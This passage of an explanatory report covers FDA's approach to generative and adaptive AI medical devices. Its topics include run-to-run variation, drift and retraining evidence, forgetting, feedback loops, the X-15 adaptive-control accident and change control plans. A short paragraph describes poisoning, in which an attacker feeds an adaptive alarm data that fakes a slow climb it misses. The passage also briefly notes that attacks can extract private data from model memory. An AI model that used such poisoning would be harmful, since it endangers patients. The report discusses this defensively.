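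The discussion paper sets no number of runs and no pass mark. A pass mark for reproducibility alone would be a mistake, because Model A is perfectly reproducible but no more accurate on average than Model B, whose outputs vary. Manufacturers would have to set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, and the people who mark the answers would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. According to Innolitics, FDA would require the same independence of a language model used as a marker. This is sensible, because a marker built on the same foundation model as the device might share its mistakes and mark them as correct.

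### Clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs with real patients and staff, so FDA describes five ways to confirm the results, in rising order of rigour:

- running the device on records of past patients
- "shadow" deployment, in which the device processes current cases but clinicians do not see its outputs
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge its outputs on real cases
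- a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may assign them to groups at random.

FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study.

Testing on past records and in shadow deployment suits systems with varying outputs particularly well. No output reaches a patient, so testers can run each case ten times and see which answers change. In a prospective study, each patient normally gets the result of one run, so the study measures average performance but doesn't show what another run would have recommended.

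Many questions put to a generative device have no single correct answer, so FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median clinician. A device could match the median clinician and still give many answers that the panel would reject. FDA also asks how large such studies should be, which depends partly on how much the answers vary.

Manufacturers can reduce the amount of varying output they have to test. Innolitics cites UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. It uses a language model to handle the conversation and contains a deterministic protocol. Engineers can verify such a protocol in the usual way, so they need repeated runs mainly to check that the language model passes it the same facts each time.

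### When the supplier changes the model

FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes that a foundation model's developer makes without their involvement. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, mentions contracts and technical controls as examples. A manufacturer could also rerun the original benchmarks on the modified device.

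Innolitics proposed in 2024 that manufacturers rerun a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes. This works best when outputs are deterministic, because a single different answer shows that something has changed. Model B's score on 1,000 images would vary by chance from night to night, typically by about 0.6 percentage points, so a real drop of half a point would be hard to notice without many more runs.

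FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which the developer of a foundation model could confidentially describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and its known failures in healthcare, and commit to announcing updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but they would still have to show that their own products were safe. The file's value depends on whether developers choose to disclose this information, and FDA acknowledges that they have limited incentive to do so.

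### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

According to the paper, FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if its manufacturer monitored it more closely in use. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift.

Innolitics, which had advocated this trade since 2024, argues that a premarket study tests one version in one population, months before launch, and that monitoring finds failures nobody could have predicted. It also says the trade would save manufacturers money, and it sells them related services. The argument about unpredictable failures is sound, but patients would be exposed to any fault that testing could have caught first. It also leaves open how much monitoring can detect.

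In *Regulating a Moving Target*, an article on a law firm's blog, Lenz (2026) doubts that FDA will follow through. Earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data as a substitute. Lenz adds that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

### Criticisms and comments

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The paper received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

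Much of the criticism concerns missing detail. Covington points out that FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices, or which generative functions count as medical devices. It also warns that formal policy may be years away. FDA took years to follow its 2019 discussion paper on machine learning with its main guidance documents.

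A more basic gap, according to Lenz, is that FDA does not discuss how a manufacturer should write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Acceptance criteria normally come from those requirements. A requirement might be that the device recognises a heart attack in at least 99% of runs on every test case, or in at least 99% of runs averaged across all cases. Model A would fail the first kind of requirement on 2% of cases, however high its average. Lenz also observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, which may confuse more than it clarifies.

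In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that manufacturers and reviewers place similar devices in the same part of the grid. It fears that small differences in classification could cause large differences in regulatory burden, and that companies would design products around the boundaries. It also wants tests of specific clinical tasks instead of claims about general "competency".

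Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. Variation in outputs strengthens their argument, because a doctor who sees one output cannot know whether another run would have contradicted it.

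Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states license doctors, so a federal assessment modelled on licensing could make it unclear which regulator is in charge.

### Do clinicians vary as much?

The analogy with doctors also bears on Klimas's question of whether regulators hold AI to a standard that they don't apply to people. Different people may judge the same case differently, and one person may judge it differently on another day. Repeated runs of one model correspond to the second kind of variation, but a patient usually sees whichever doctor is available and so is exposed to both.

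*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on AI-run oral exams, summarises several studies of inconsistency among human examiners. In clinical examinations for British physicians, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail results. Pairs of examiners at five medical schools agreed poorly about identical performances. Among 28 people who graded computing work with a shared marking scheme, agreement was close to zero, and individuals were inconsistent when regrading the same work.

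By comparison, two runs of Model B disagree on about one image in 25. The figures aren't equivalent, since marking a student differs from diagnosing a patient, and the paper's case for AI examiners is stronger if human examiners are unreliable. Still, these results make it hard to argue that variation alone should disqualify a system from a task that people perform.

Human errors are also partly stable. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) asked people simple reasoning questions, such as where Chicago is relative to someone who was facing it and then turned right, and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People's first and second answers were moderately consistent, though how consistent depended on the type of question. People therefore seem to resemble Models C and D more than Model A or B, because they tend to get certain questions wrong but each attempt also involves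 some luck.

The analogy gives weaker support for trusting a sample of test questions. An examiner who sees a doctor manage a difficult case of kidney failure can reasonably assume that the doctor can also count the tablets in a picture. Kelly and colleagues' results show that this assumption is unsafe for AI models, which can perform at an expert level and still fail elementary tasks. A benchmark for a device therefore has to include easy tasks that nobody would put in a medical exam. This supports the Chamber's preference for testing specific tasks over inferring general competence.

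### Copies of one model share their errors

Copies of a model all have the same weaknesses, whereas doctors' weaknesses vary. Suppose 5% of doctors would overlook a certain drug interaction. In 1,000 hospitals with one doctor each, about 50 doctors would make the mistake, and colleagues elsewhere might notice it. If all the hospitals used the same model and it overlooked the interaction, the mistake would occur in all 1,000, and asking a second copy for its opinion would not help.

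Varying outputs reduce this problem only when errors are random, as Model B's are. Copies of Model D would usually give the same wrong answer for a difficult image. Doctors share errors too, since many learned from the same textbooks and some cases are difficult for everyone. But examiners often disagree with one another, which suggests that people's judgements overlap much less than those of identical copies.

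One advantage of shared errors is that a manufacturer who finds a fault in one copy can correct it in all of them. Retraining 50 doctors is slower, and someone must first identify the doctors who need it. A regulator can therefore reasonably accept as much run-to-run variation from a device as from a clinician, while demanding a lower rate of repeated errors. Measuring that rate requires many different cases as well as repeated runs. A second opinion from a clinician or a differently built system offers more protection than another run of the same model.

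## What is gained and what is risked when a system learns in use?

Tests before release measure how a frozen model performs under the test conditions. Conditions may change after release, for example when a hospital changes its laboratory equipment or a factory starts making a different product, but the model's parameters stay the same. Learning in use can correct for such changes, as can ordinary updates, but a system that changes itself can also get worse.

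### How a frozen model goes out of date

The failure probability of a frozen model is Σ q(x) · Pr(x), where q(x) is the chance of a wrong answer to input x and Pr(x) is the chance that x occurs. Drift can change either factor. In **data drift**, the mix of inputs changes, which changes Pr(x). In **concept drift**, the right answer to an input changes, so q(x) changes even though the model's output does not. For example, a better treatment may let most patients survive a set of symptoms that used to be deadly. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* also describes **setting drift**, which occurs when people use a model in a different setting from the one its training data came from.

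Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give a clinical example from seven Toronto hospitals in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*. Their model predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. At one hospital, doctors began ordering fewer of two common blood tests, and the score for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Two other hospitals made what seems a bigger change, switching to a more sensitive test for heart damage, but it caused no detectable shift.

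Factories have a similar problem. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines models at Bosch that use sensor data to predict when machines will need maintenance. Over five years, the data grew to cover 25 product configurations. Each new one produced data that the existing model had not been trained on, while earlier ones stayed in production.

Some drift calls for repair rather than learning. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI systems in use, linked declining performance more strongly to missing inputs, late data and changes in the available measurements than to changes in the patients. If a laboratory feed starts to arrive late, a model that learned to predict without it would hide a fault that should be fixed.

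### Frozen models that declined and frozen models that didn't

A model can keep ranking patients correctly while its probabilities become wrong. If better care halves every patient's risk, the ranking stays the same, but the model still assigns a 20% risk to a patient whose risk is now 10%. Statisticians call the ability to rank **discrimination** and the accuracy of the probabilities **calibration**.

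The best-known long study is *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017). The researchers built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven kept their discrimination but came to overpredict the risk of kidney injury. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the neural network and the random forest, which combines many decision trees. *Validation is not enough* reports that calibration also failed first in newer systems, while AUROC stayed acceptable for long periods. A hospital that tracks only AUROC would therefore notice the calibration failure late.

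Other frozen models have continued to perform well. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a 2026 study from Hong Kong, trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The 2008 model scored 0.852 for discrimination and the 2017 model scored 0.878, a difference of less than 0.03 over nine years. The 2013 model scored highest, at 0.881. Discrimination had also held up in the kidney study.

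*Predicting tigecycline-related adverse events in infected patients* found no significant difference between original and updated models for predicting an antibiotic's side effects. Its later test groups had only 380 and 114 patients, too few to rule out a modest difference. A model's age seems to be a poor guide to how well it still performs, because any decline depends on what has changed around it.

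### Never, periodically or continuously

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison of update policies. When a child arrives at the emergency department of Perth Children's Hospital in Australia, the model estimates the child's chance of admission. The sum of these chances predicts how many beds the hospital will need that day. The hospital admits about 38 children a day through the department. Williams and colleagues replayed five years of records under ten policies and measured how many beds each policy's predictions were off by per day, on average. The last column below shows how much of the improvement from weekly retraining, compared with never retraining, each policy achieved.

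| Retraining | Average daily error (beds) | Share of the weekly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.69 | 0% |
| Every three years | 5.86 | 36% |
| Every two years | 3.94 | 73% |
| Every year | 4.08 | 71% |
| Every six months | 3.53 | 81% |
| Every three months | 3.69 | 78% |
| Every two months | 2.88 | 94% |
| Every month | 2.73 | 97% |
| Every two weeks | 2.61 | 99% |
| Every week | 2.57 | 100% |

Monthly retraining captured nearly all of the gain, and its difference from weekly retraining was not statistically significant. The figures don't fall steadily, probably because the date of an update matters when conditions change suddenly. Western Australia had its largest wave of COVID-19 in early 2022, and the frozen model's error rose from 2.7 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024. Its AUROC fell much less, from 0.852 to 0.799.

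This was a simulation on past records. Its conditions favoured frequent retraining, because the hospital soon learns which children it admitted and retraining takes about five minutes on four powerful GPUs. Even so, retraining weekly instead of monthly reduced the error by only about 0.15 beds.

More frequent updates can also be useless if each one relies on too little data. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) tested several updating policies on a model of survival after lung transplants. The frozen model had a Brier score of 0.118, where lower is better. A model with all 15 parameters refitted every quarter, on that quarter's patients alone, had the same score and ranked patients less accurately. Each quarter included only about 60 deaths to learn from. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance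 Drift* warns of this risk, known as overfitting, when engineers discard old data and refit on a small new set.

Adjusting a single parameter worked better. A recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its output p:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b · log(p / (1 − p))

The simplest version fixes b at 1 and re-estimates only a, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Deaths within a year of a transplant fell from 17.8% in the original data to 13.2% in the later data. A rough correction for that change multiplies the odds by 0.70, so a predicted risk of 30% becomes 23%. Re-estimating a every quarter, 24 times in all, lowered the Brier score to 0.113, while re-estimating it every two years, three times in all, lowered it to 0.114. On these rounded figures, three updates achieved about four-fifths of the improvement from 24.

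Updating a model only when monitoring finds a problem can further reduce the number of updates. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises Davis and colleagues' later study of kidney injury after heart catheterisation. Over six years, monitoring led to one retraining and two recalibrations, which kept the model well calibrated while the original overpredicted risk. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues also found that updates triggered by drift worked better than updates at fixed intervals. They report an AUROC advantage of 0.44 over a frozen model during the pandemic, which is too large to take at face value because the frozen model would have had to be little better than guessing.

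Updating a model doesn't always restore its accuracy. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models of surgical outcomes (readmissions, deaths and pneumonia) from 2014 to 2023, each recalibrated between two and six times. All three recovered their calibration, but only the readmissions model also recovered its accuracy.

Few studies include anything close to continuous learning. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* compared an original model, a fully retrained one and one that researchers had updated incrementally with a year of new data. All three performed about equally well in 2023, when resistance rates had barely changed. *How do I update my model?* examined software that forecasts how a business process will turn out. Models that were never updated performed badly. Incremental updates matched full retraining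 in quality and took almost no time, whereas full retraining took hours or days.

None of these clinical comparisons tested a model that learned after every patient. Judging by the Perth figures, such a model would probably perform only slightly better than one retrained weekly in that hospital. The benefit could be larger where conditions change within days and the correct answers become known just as quickly.

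### Learning faster means following more noise

The alarm with a running average shows why there is a limit to useful speed. Its average moves a fraction α of the way towards each reading. If a patient's true level rises steadily by d per reading, the gap between each new reading and the average settles at d/α. If the true level is constant and the readings scatter randomly around it with standard deviation σ, the average itself scatters with standard deviation

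σ · √(α / (2 − α))

With α = 0.1 and a rise of 0.09 per reading, the gap is 0.9 and the average keeps 23% of the scatter. Raising α to 0.5 shrinks the gap to 0.18 but keeps 58% of the scatter, and no value of α makes both small. The quarterly refit of the transplant model had the same problem on a larger scale, with 15 parameters following the scatter in 60 deaths.

A system also has to wait for an outcome before it can learn from it, and one-year survival after a transplant takes a year to observe. Schnellinger and colleagues' simulation used each quarter's one-year outcomes to adjust predictions for the next quarter. No hospital could do this, so real updates would lag further behind. Continuous learning has no advantage over a monthly update when the outcomes arrive months late.

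### One hospital, one machine, one patient

A frozen model is weakest where a site or person differs from the average, because a new release usually gives everyone the same parameters. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that training on data from all seven hospitals improved the AUROC by about 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Tuning the model to one type of hospital then helped at six of the seven sites. But the model got steadily worse at academic hospitals as they tuned it on more data from community hospitals.

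None of this required learning in use. Engineers can tune a version for each hospital, test it there and freeze it. They can also keep one shared model and recalibrate it separately for each hospital. *Development and validation of an early warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a design by Dutch researchers that works this way, with a new recalibration every month. The manufacturer then has to keep track of many versions, but somebody can examine each one before patients depend on it.

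A shared model can be better than separate models for every machine, which each have less data to learn from. At Bosch, Feuerriegel found that continual-learning methods, which add new knowledge to one model while protecting what it has already learned, predicted better than a separate model for each configuration.

The strongest case for adaptation is that patients differ. A fixed alarm limit of 9 suits a patient whose readings are normally about 8, but the alarm would sound constantly for a patient whose readings are normally 12. A monthly software release can't solve this, because two patients in adjacent beds can need different limits. The running average adjusts the limit to each patient within a few dozen readings.

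However, a frozen model can often take the patient's history as an input. The Perth model receives the number of times a child has come to the hospital and been admitted in the past 12 months. Its predictions for that child change as the history grows, while its parameters stay fixed. Testers can check such a model on many histories before release.

### Forgetting

Training changes a system's parameters to reduce its error on the current data. If those data leave out old cases, the changes can make the system worse at handling them. Researchers call a severe decline of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

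A model with one parameter θ is enough to show it. Suppose old cases have an error of (θ − 2)² and new cases an error of (θ − 6)². Training on the old cases sets θ to 2. Further training on the new cases alone moves it to 6, where their error is zero and the error on old cases has risen from 0 to 16. One remedy is to penalise movement away from the old value:

(θ − 6)² + k(θ − 2)²

With k = 1, the best value is θ = 4, which leaves an error of 4 on both kinds of case. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, applies a similar penalty to every parameter of a neural network, with larger penalties for the parameters that mattered most to the old task. A large network has many parameters, so training can often find values that suit both old and new cases much better than a compromise on one parameter could.

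Another remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data, which requires keeping them. Feuerriegel notes that storing all the sensor data is often infeasible in high-volume manufacturing. At Bosch, the continual-learning methods, which protect old knowledge, reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning and online learning. Subasri and colleagues also saw forgetting in a clinical model when they trained it for longer at each update.

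Forgetting is dangerous in safety-critical work because rare cases are the easiest to lose. If a monitor encounters a certain heart rhythm once a year, learning from other patients in between may overwrite what it had learned about that rhythm, and its average accuracy would hardly change. Engineers can check for this before releasing an update by testing it on a fixed set of rare cases. An adaptive system would have to run such a check on itself after every change.

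### When advice changes the data

A useful medical model changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose 30% of patients with certain symptoms deteriorate if nobody treats them early. A model warns doctors whenever the risk exceeds 20%, and early treatment prevents two-thirds of the deteriorations, so only 10% of these patients now get worse. If the model keeps learning from patient records, it lowers its estimate to 10% and stops warning. Doctors stop treating these patients early, and 30% deteriorate again until the model raises its estimate and resumes its warnings. Patients are harmed each time the warnings stop, even though every update follows the data correctly.

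*Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* describes this mechanism in T-MACS, an algorithm that helps doctors diagnose heart problems. When doctors act on T-MACS's results, they change which patients appear in the data and how those patients' test results relate to their outcomes, so the algorithm's measured performance can fall.

Engineers who retrain a model once a year can make the same mistake, but they have time to notice that treatment explains the improvement. To correct for the effect of treatment, they need a record of who received it and why, or a comparison group whose doctors saw no warning. The comparison group raises an ethical problem if the warnings work. This feedback loop erases a correct warning, unlike the loop in the inspection system discussed under the EU AI Act, which reinforced a bias.

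### Bad data

An adaptive system learns from all its input, including faulty readings and wrong labels. Suppose the average in the running-average alarm is 8 when a loose cable produces a single reading of 38. The alarm sounds, and a nurse fixes the cable. But the faulty reading has raised the average to 11, so a reading of 10, which would have set off the alarm a minute earlier, no longer does. A reading of 10 won't set it off again until the device has taken eleven normal readings of 8. A frozen device would have given one false alarm and then worked as before.

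Wrong labels can have a more lasting effect. In Bhandari's example, quality staff approved a tool's faulty risk classes for months because the classes looked plausible. If the tool had learned from those approvals, each one would have strengthened the error.

An attacker can deliberately supply bad data, which security researchers call poisoning. The attacker only has to influence the data the software learns from, without breaking into the software itself. For example, an attacker could fake the kind of slow climb that the alarm misses. A manufacturer that releases periodic updates can also train on poisoned data, but it can screen the data and test the result before releasing the update.

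### The loss of the X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. The third X-15 had an adaptive (self-adjusting) flight control system. It broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with such a system.

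The system, the MH-96, adjusted its own **gain**, which is how far it moved the control surfaces in response to a given rotation of the aircraft. The gain has to be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but a high gain in dense air makes the aircraft shake. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. This method required neither measurements of the air nor exact knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The MH-96 used no machine learning, but like the alarm it changed its own parameters according to the signals it received.

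It worked well for most of its 65 flights. For flights out of the atmosphere, NASA considered the aircraft superior to the two X-15s with conventional controls, because the high gain damped unwanted motion early in the return. In a simulator, the system could also cope with changes in stability that would have made the basic aircraft impossible to fly.

Its weakness was that the oscillation was only an indirect sign of the right gain. Electrical noise, turbulence or the pilot's own movements could push the gain too low. Large commands could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, which made the gain rise too high. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a violent demand in one direction could leave no control in the other. According to NASA, this made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

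*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs Adams's last flight second by second. A minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a scientific experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Nobody had tested the equipment under flight conditions, because management did not require it. Adams reported two malfunction lights and later the loss of automatic damping in pitch and roll. The ground controller kept assuring him that the flight looked good.

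The aircraft was meanwhile drifting sideways. Adams probably misread an instrument that had two display modes. He switched to manual control of the small steering rockets but left the MH-96 on. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and close to five times the speed of sound.

At 10:34:30 the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits, as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations by switching the system off.

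The adaptive system therefore did not start the accident, and Barshi and colleagues also believe that the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. But the oscillations came after the spin had ended, when there may still have been a chance to recover. The MH-96 was already known to tend to oscillate near its maximum gain, so the problem could have been identified without adaptation in flight. NASA did not abandon adaptive control, and its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that adaptive controls for the Space Launch System rocket borrow concepts from the X-15.

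### New errors on cases once handled correctly

An update can raise average accuracy and still cause errors in cases the system used to get right. Suppose an old model reads 9,500 of 10,000 images correctly and a new one reads 9,600. The new model may have corrected 300 old errors and introduced 200 new ones. Based on the two accuracy figures alone, the number of new errors could be anywhere from 0 to 400.

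Bansal, Nushi and colleagues proposed a measure for this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019):

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

In the example it is 9,300 / 9,500, or 97.9%. Bansal and colleagues were concerned with people who work alongside a model and learn when to trust it. A doctor who knows a tool is reliable on fractures may stop checking those images. If an update introduces errors on fractures, the doctor and the tool together can do worse than before, even though the tool alone has improved.

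Yan, Xiong and colleagues call such errors "negative flips" in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). Their method gives extra weight during training to the examples the old model got right, so that the new model stays close to the old one on those examples but can differ on the rest. This reduces negative flips but doesn't eliminate them.

A compatibility of 100% would mean that the new version fails only where the old one did, and old test results are most useful in that case. A manufacturer can estimate compatibility before each release and warn users about the kinds of case that got worse. When a system learns in use, there is no release before which to do this, and a doctor may discover a new error only by relying on the system to behave as it did before.

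### Copies that diverge

If 1,000 hospitals install the same adaptive system, they will soon have 1,000 different systems, because each copy learns from its own hospital's patients and staff mistakes. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, each copy would need 3,000 tests without a failure, or 3 million in total, unless the manufacturer can show that the copies still behave alike.

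Repairs become harder too, because a fault may exist in some hospitals' copies but not in others, and replacing the parameters everywhere would erase what each copy had learned. Two patients with identical records could also get different recommendations because they live in different towns.

Divergence could give a second opinion from another hospital's copy some value, but all the copies start from the same parameters and probably keep many of the same weaknesses.

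Local recalibration avoids most of the problem. If hospitals share a frozen model and differ only in the values of a and b, an inspector can use each hospital's two values to calculate exactly how their outputs differ.

### What continual learning can do in 2026

The term "continual learning" covers more than learning in use. Methods like those Feuerriegel tested can also run in a manufacturer's laboratory, where engineers test and freeze each new version before release. Continual learning is already on sale. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announces a feature from MVTec, a maker of industrial image-recognition software, that uses it to adapt models to changing production environments. A factory that buys such a product needs to ask whether the model changes by itself or only when an engineer retrains and approves it.

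*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) sorts continual learning methods for language models by what they change. Some change the context, which is the text the model receives with a request. Others change the model's parameters or a separate memory that persists between requests.

The easiest way for a model to learn in use is through its context. It can pick up a new procedure from a few examples in its prompt. But *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) points out that the model loses this knowledge when the session ends, and that repeated changes to its parameters often cause forgetting. The paper proposes that models alternate between active periods and "sleep", in which they consolidate what they have learned. For a regulated product, a sleep phase could provide a fixed time to test the changed model before it resumes work.

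Updating a model's parameters reliably during use remains an unsolved problem. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) lists large-scale lifelong memory without full retraining among the central open problems. Some architectures update themselves while answering, but they reintroduce the problem of forgetting and can become unstable when the data change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends changing parameters less often than memory, and only with regression tests, which check that earlier abilities survive.

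*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployed models is the loss of certification, not the computing time. Test reports, safety reviews and approvals refer to one particular set of parameters. Suppliers often round parameters heavily before release. If a file stores a parameter to the nearest 0.1, a stored 0.3 could stand for anything between 0.25 and 0.35. The paper proposes that the model learn by moving its parameters only within such ranges, so the released file never changes.

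Keeping the released file unchanged while the model learns is useful for recovery, since the operator can discard what the model has learned and return to the released version. It is a much less convincing way to preserve certification. The approvals depended on how the model behaved, and learning is pointless unless it changes that behaviour. An inspector who compared the released file's checksum with the one on record would find a match, even though the running model might give different answers from the one testers examined.

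Memory outside the parameters causes a similar problem. Suppose a hospital's language model has frozen parameters but saves notes from its conversations. One note records that a senior doctor prefers a higher starting dose, and the model then suggests that dose to other doctors. Its parameters still pass every check, but past use has changed its advice, just as past readings change the alarm's response. A false note can also mislead the model for as long as the note remains. *RADE* also cites attacks that extract private information from such memories.

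Notes are easier to manage than parameters. Staff can read them, delete a wrong one without affecting the rest, and keep one patient's notes away from another's. They can also save a copy of the memory with each logged answer, because an investigator would need it to replay the answer. *RADE* calls a memory without a policy "uncontrolled persistence". A hospital's policy would have to specify who may add a note, how long it lasts, and which notes need approval before they can affect treatment.

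## Can future changes be approved in advance?

In the US, the maker of an authorised medical device normally has to apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A model that needs retraining every few months could need a new application each time. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024, FDA had approved 1,678 devices of all kinds through premarket approval, its strictest route, and their makers had filed 53,315 supplementary applications, or about 32 per device.

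In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test them. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

### From a proposal to a law

In its 2019 discussion paper, FDA proposed approving a manufacturer's plan for future software changes in advance. The plan then had two parts, one listing what might change and one setting out how the manufacturer would make and test each change. Congress gave advance approval a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the US device law.

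Section 515C lets manufacturers change a device of any kind without a new application if the change is consistent with a plan that FDA has approved or cleared and the device keeps its intended use. FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling for the changed device, and a duty to notify if the device stops working as intended. Competitors can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the manufacturer has changed that device under its plan, competitors must compare theirs with the version that FDA reviewed, not the changed one.

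FDA published its detailed advice for AI devices as a draft in April 2023. It issued the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 with the same three main parts. According to RAPS (2024), the final version covers AI in general, whereas the draft concentrated on machine learning, and adds a section on version control. The guidance isn't binding, but section 515C is. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* also lists a planned final guidance on PCCPs for medical devices generally.

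### The three parts of a plan

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor. Its AI model analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

The **description of modifications** specifies what will change and how well the changed device must perform. For the monitor, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The description must also specify how often the manufacturer expects to make changes, whether people or software will implement them, and whether every device will get the same change. FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify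 and validate.

The **modification protocol** describes the work behind each change, under four headings:

- data management, including how the manufacturer will collect new data, decide the right answer for each case, and keep test data away from the people developing the model
- retraining, including what will trigger it and which parts of the model may change
- performance evaluation, including the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks
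- update procedures, including how the new version will reach hospitals, what users will learn about it, and how the manufacturer will monitor it.

If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and not make the change.

In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. Fewer false alarms would help nurses respond to the real ones, but retraining might also make the monitor miss more episodes, perhaps mainly in one group of patients. The manufacturer has to compare the device with each change to the unmodified device, explain how the changes affect one another, and describe their cumulative effect.

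The guidance leaves the monitor's pass marks as letters, so here is an example with numbers. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and the test data contain 1,000 real episodes. The original model detects 900 of them. The retrained model misses 25 of those 900 but detects 20 that the original missed, for a total of 895. The measured loss is 0.5 points, with a standard error of

√(25 + 20 − (25 − 20)² / 1000) / 1000 ≈ 0.67 points

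The manufacturer can be 95% confident that the true loss is less than 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.67, or about 1.6 points. That is within the margin, so the new model passes on sensitivity. With only 400 episodes and the same proportions, the bound would be 2.2 points and the model would fail. A plan therefore needs to specify the amount of test data as well as the margin.

### Changes that a plan doesn't cover

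In a second version of the example, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the manufacturer has to submit a new application, because a plan covers only improvements that the manufacturer foresaw, and this one contains no method for testing predictions of a future state.

A plan also covers a change only if the manufacturer follows the agreed method. In another of FDA's examples, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains the model for a patient group named in the plan, but has to judge the results by a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. FDA would require a new application even though the plan lists the change. Significant departures from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and FDA can respond with a seizure or a court injunction.

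Changing the plan usually requires a new application too. Software for analysing skin lesions could be extended to two more smartphones if their cameras met the plan's minimum specifications. It would need a further review before it could work with heat-sensing cameras or be used by patients instead of doctors.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update that followed much the same steps. The update was to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The developers also compared the new version with the previous one in subgroups of patients, to confirm that the new one was not unacceptably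 worse in any of them. Fibresolve was a locked device before and after the update.

### What FDA says about automatic and continuous changes

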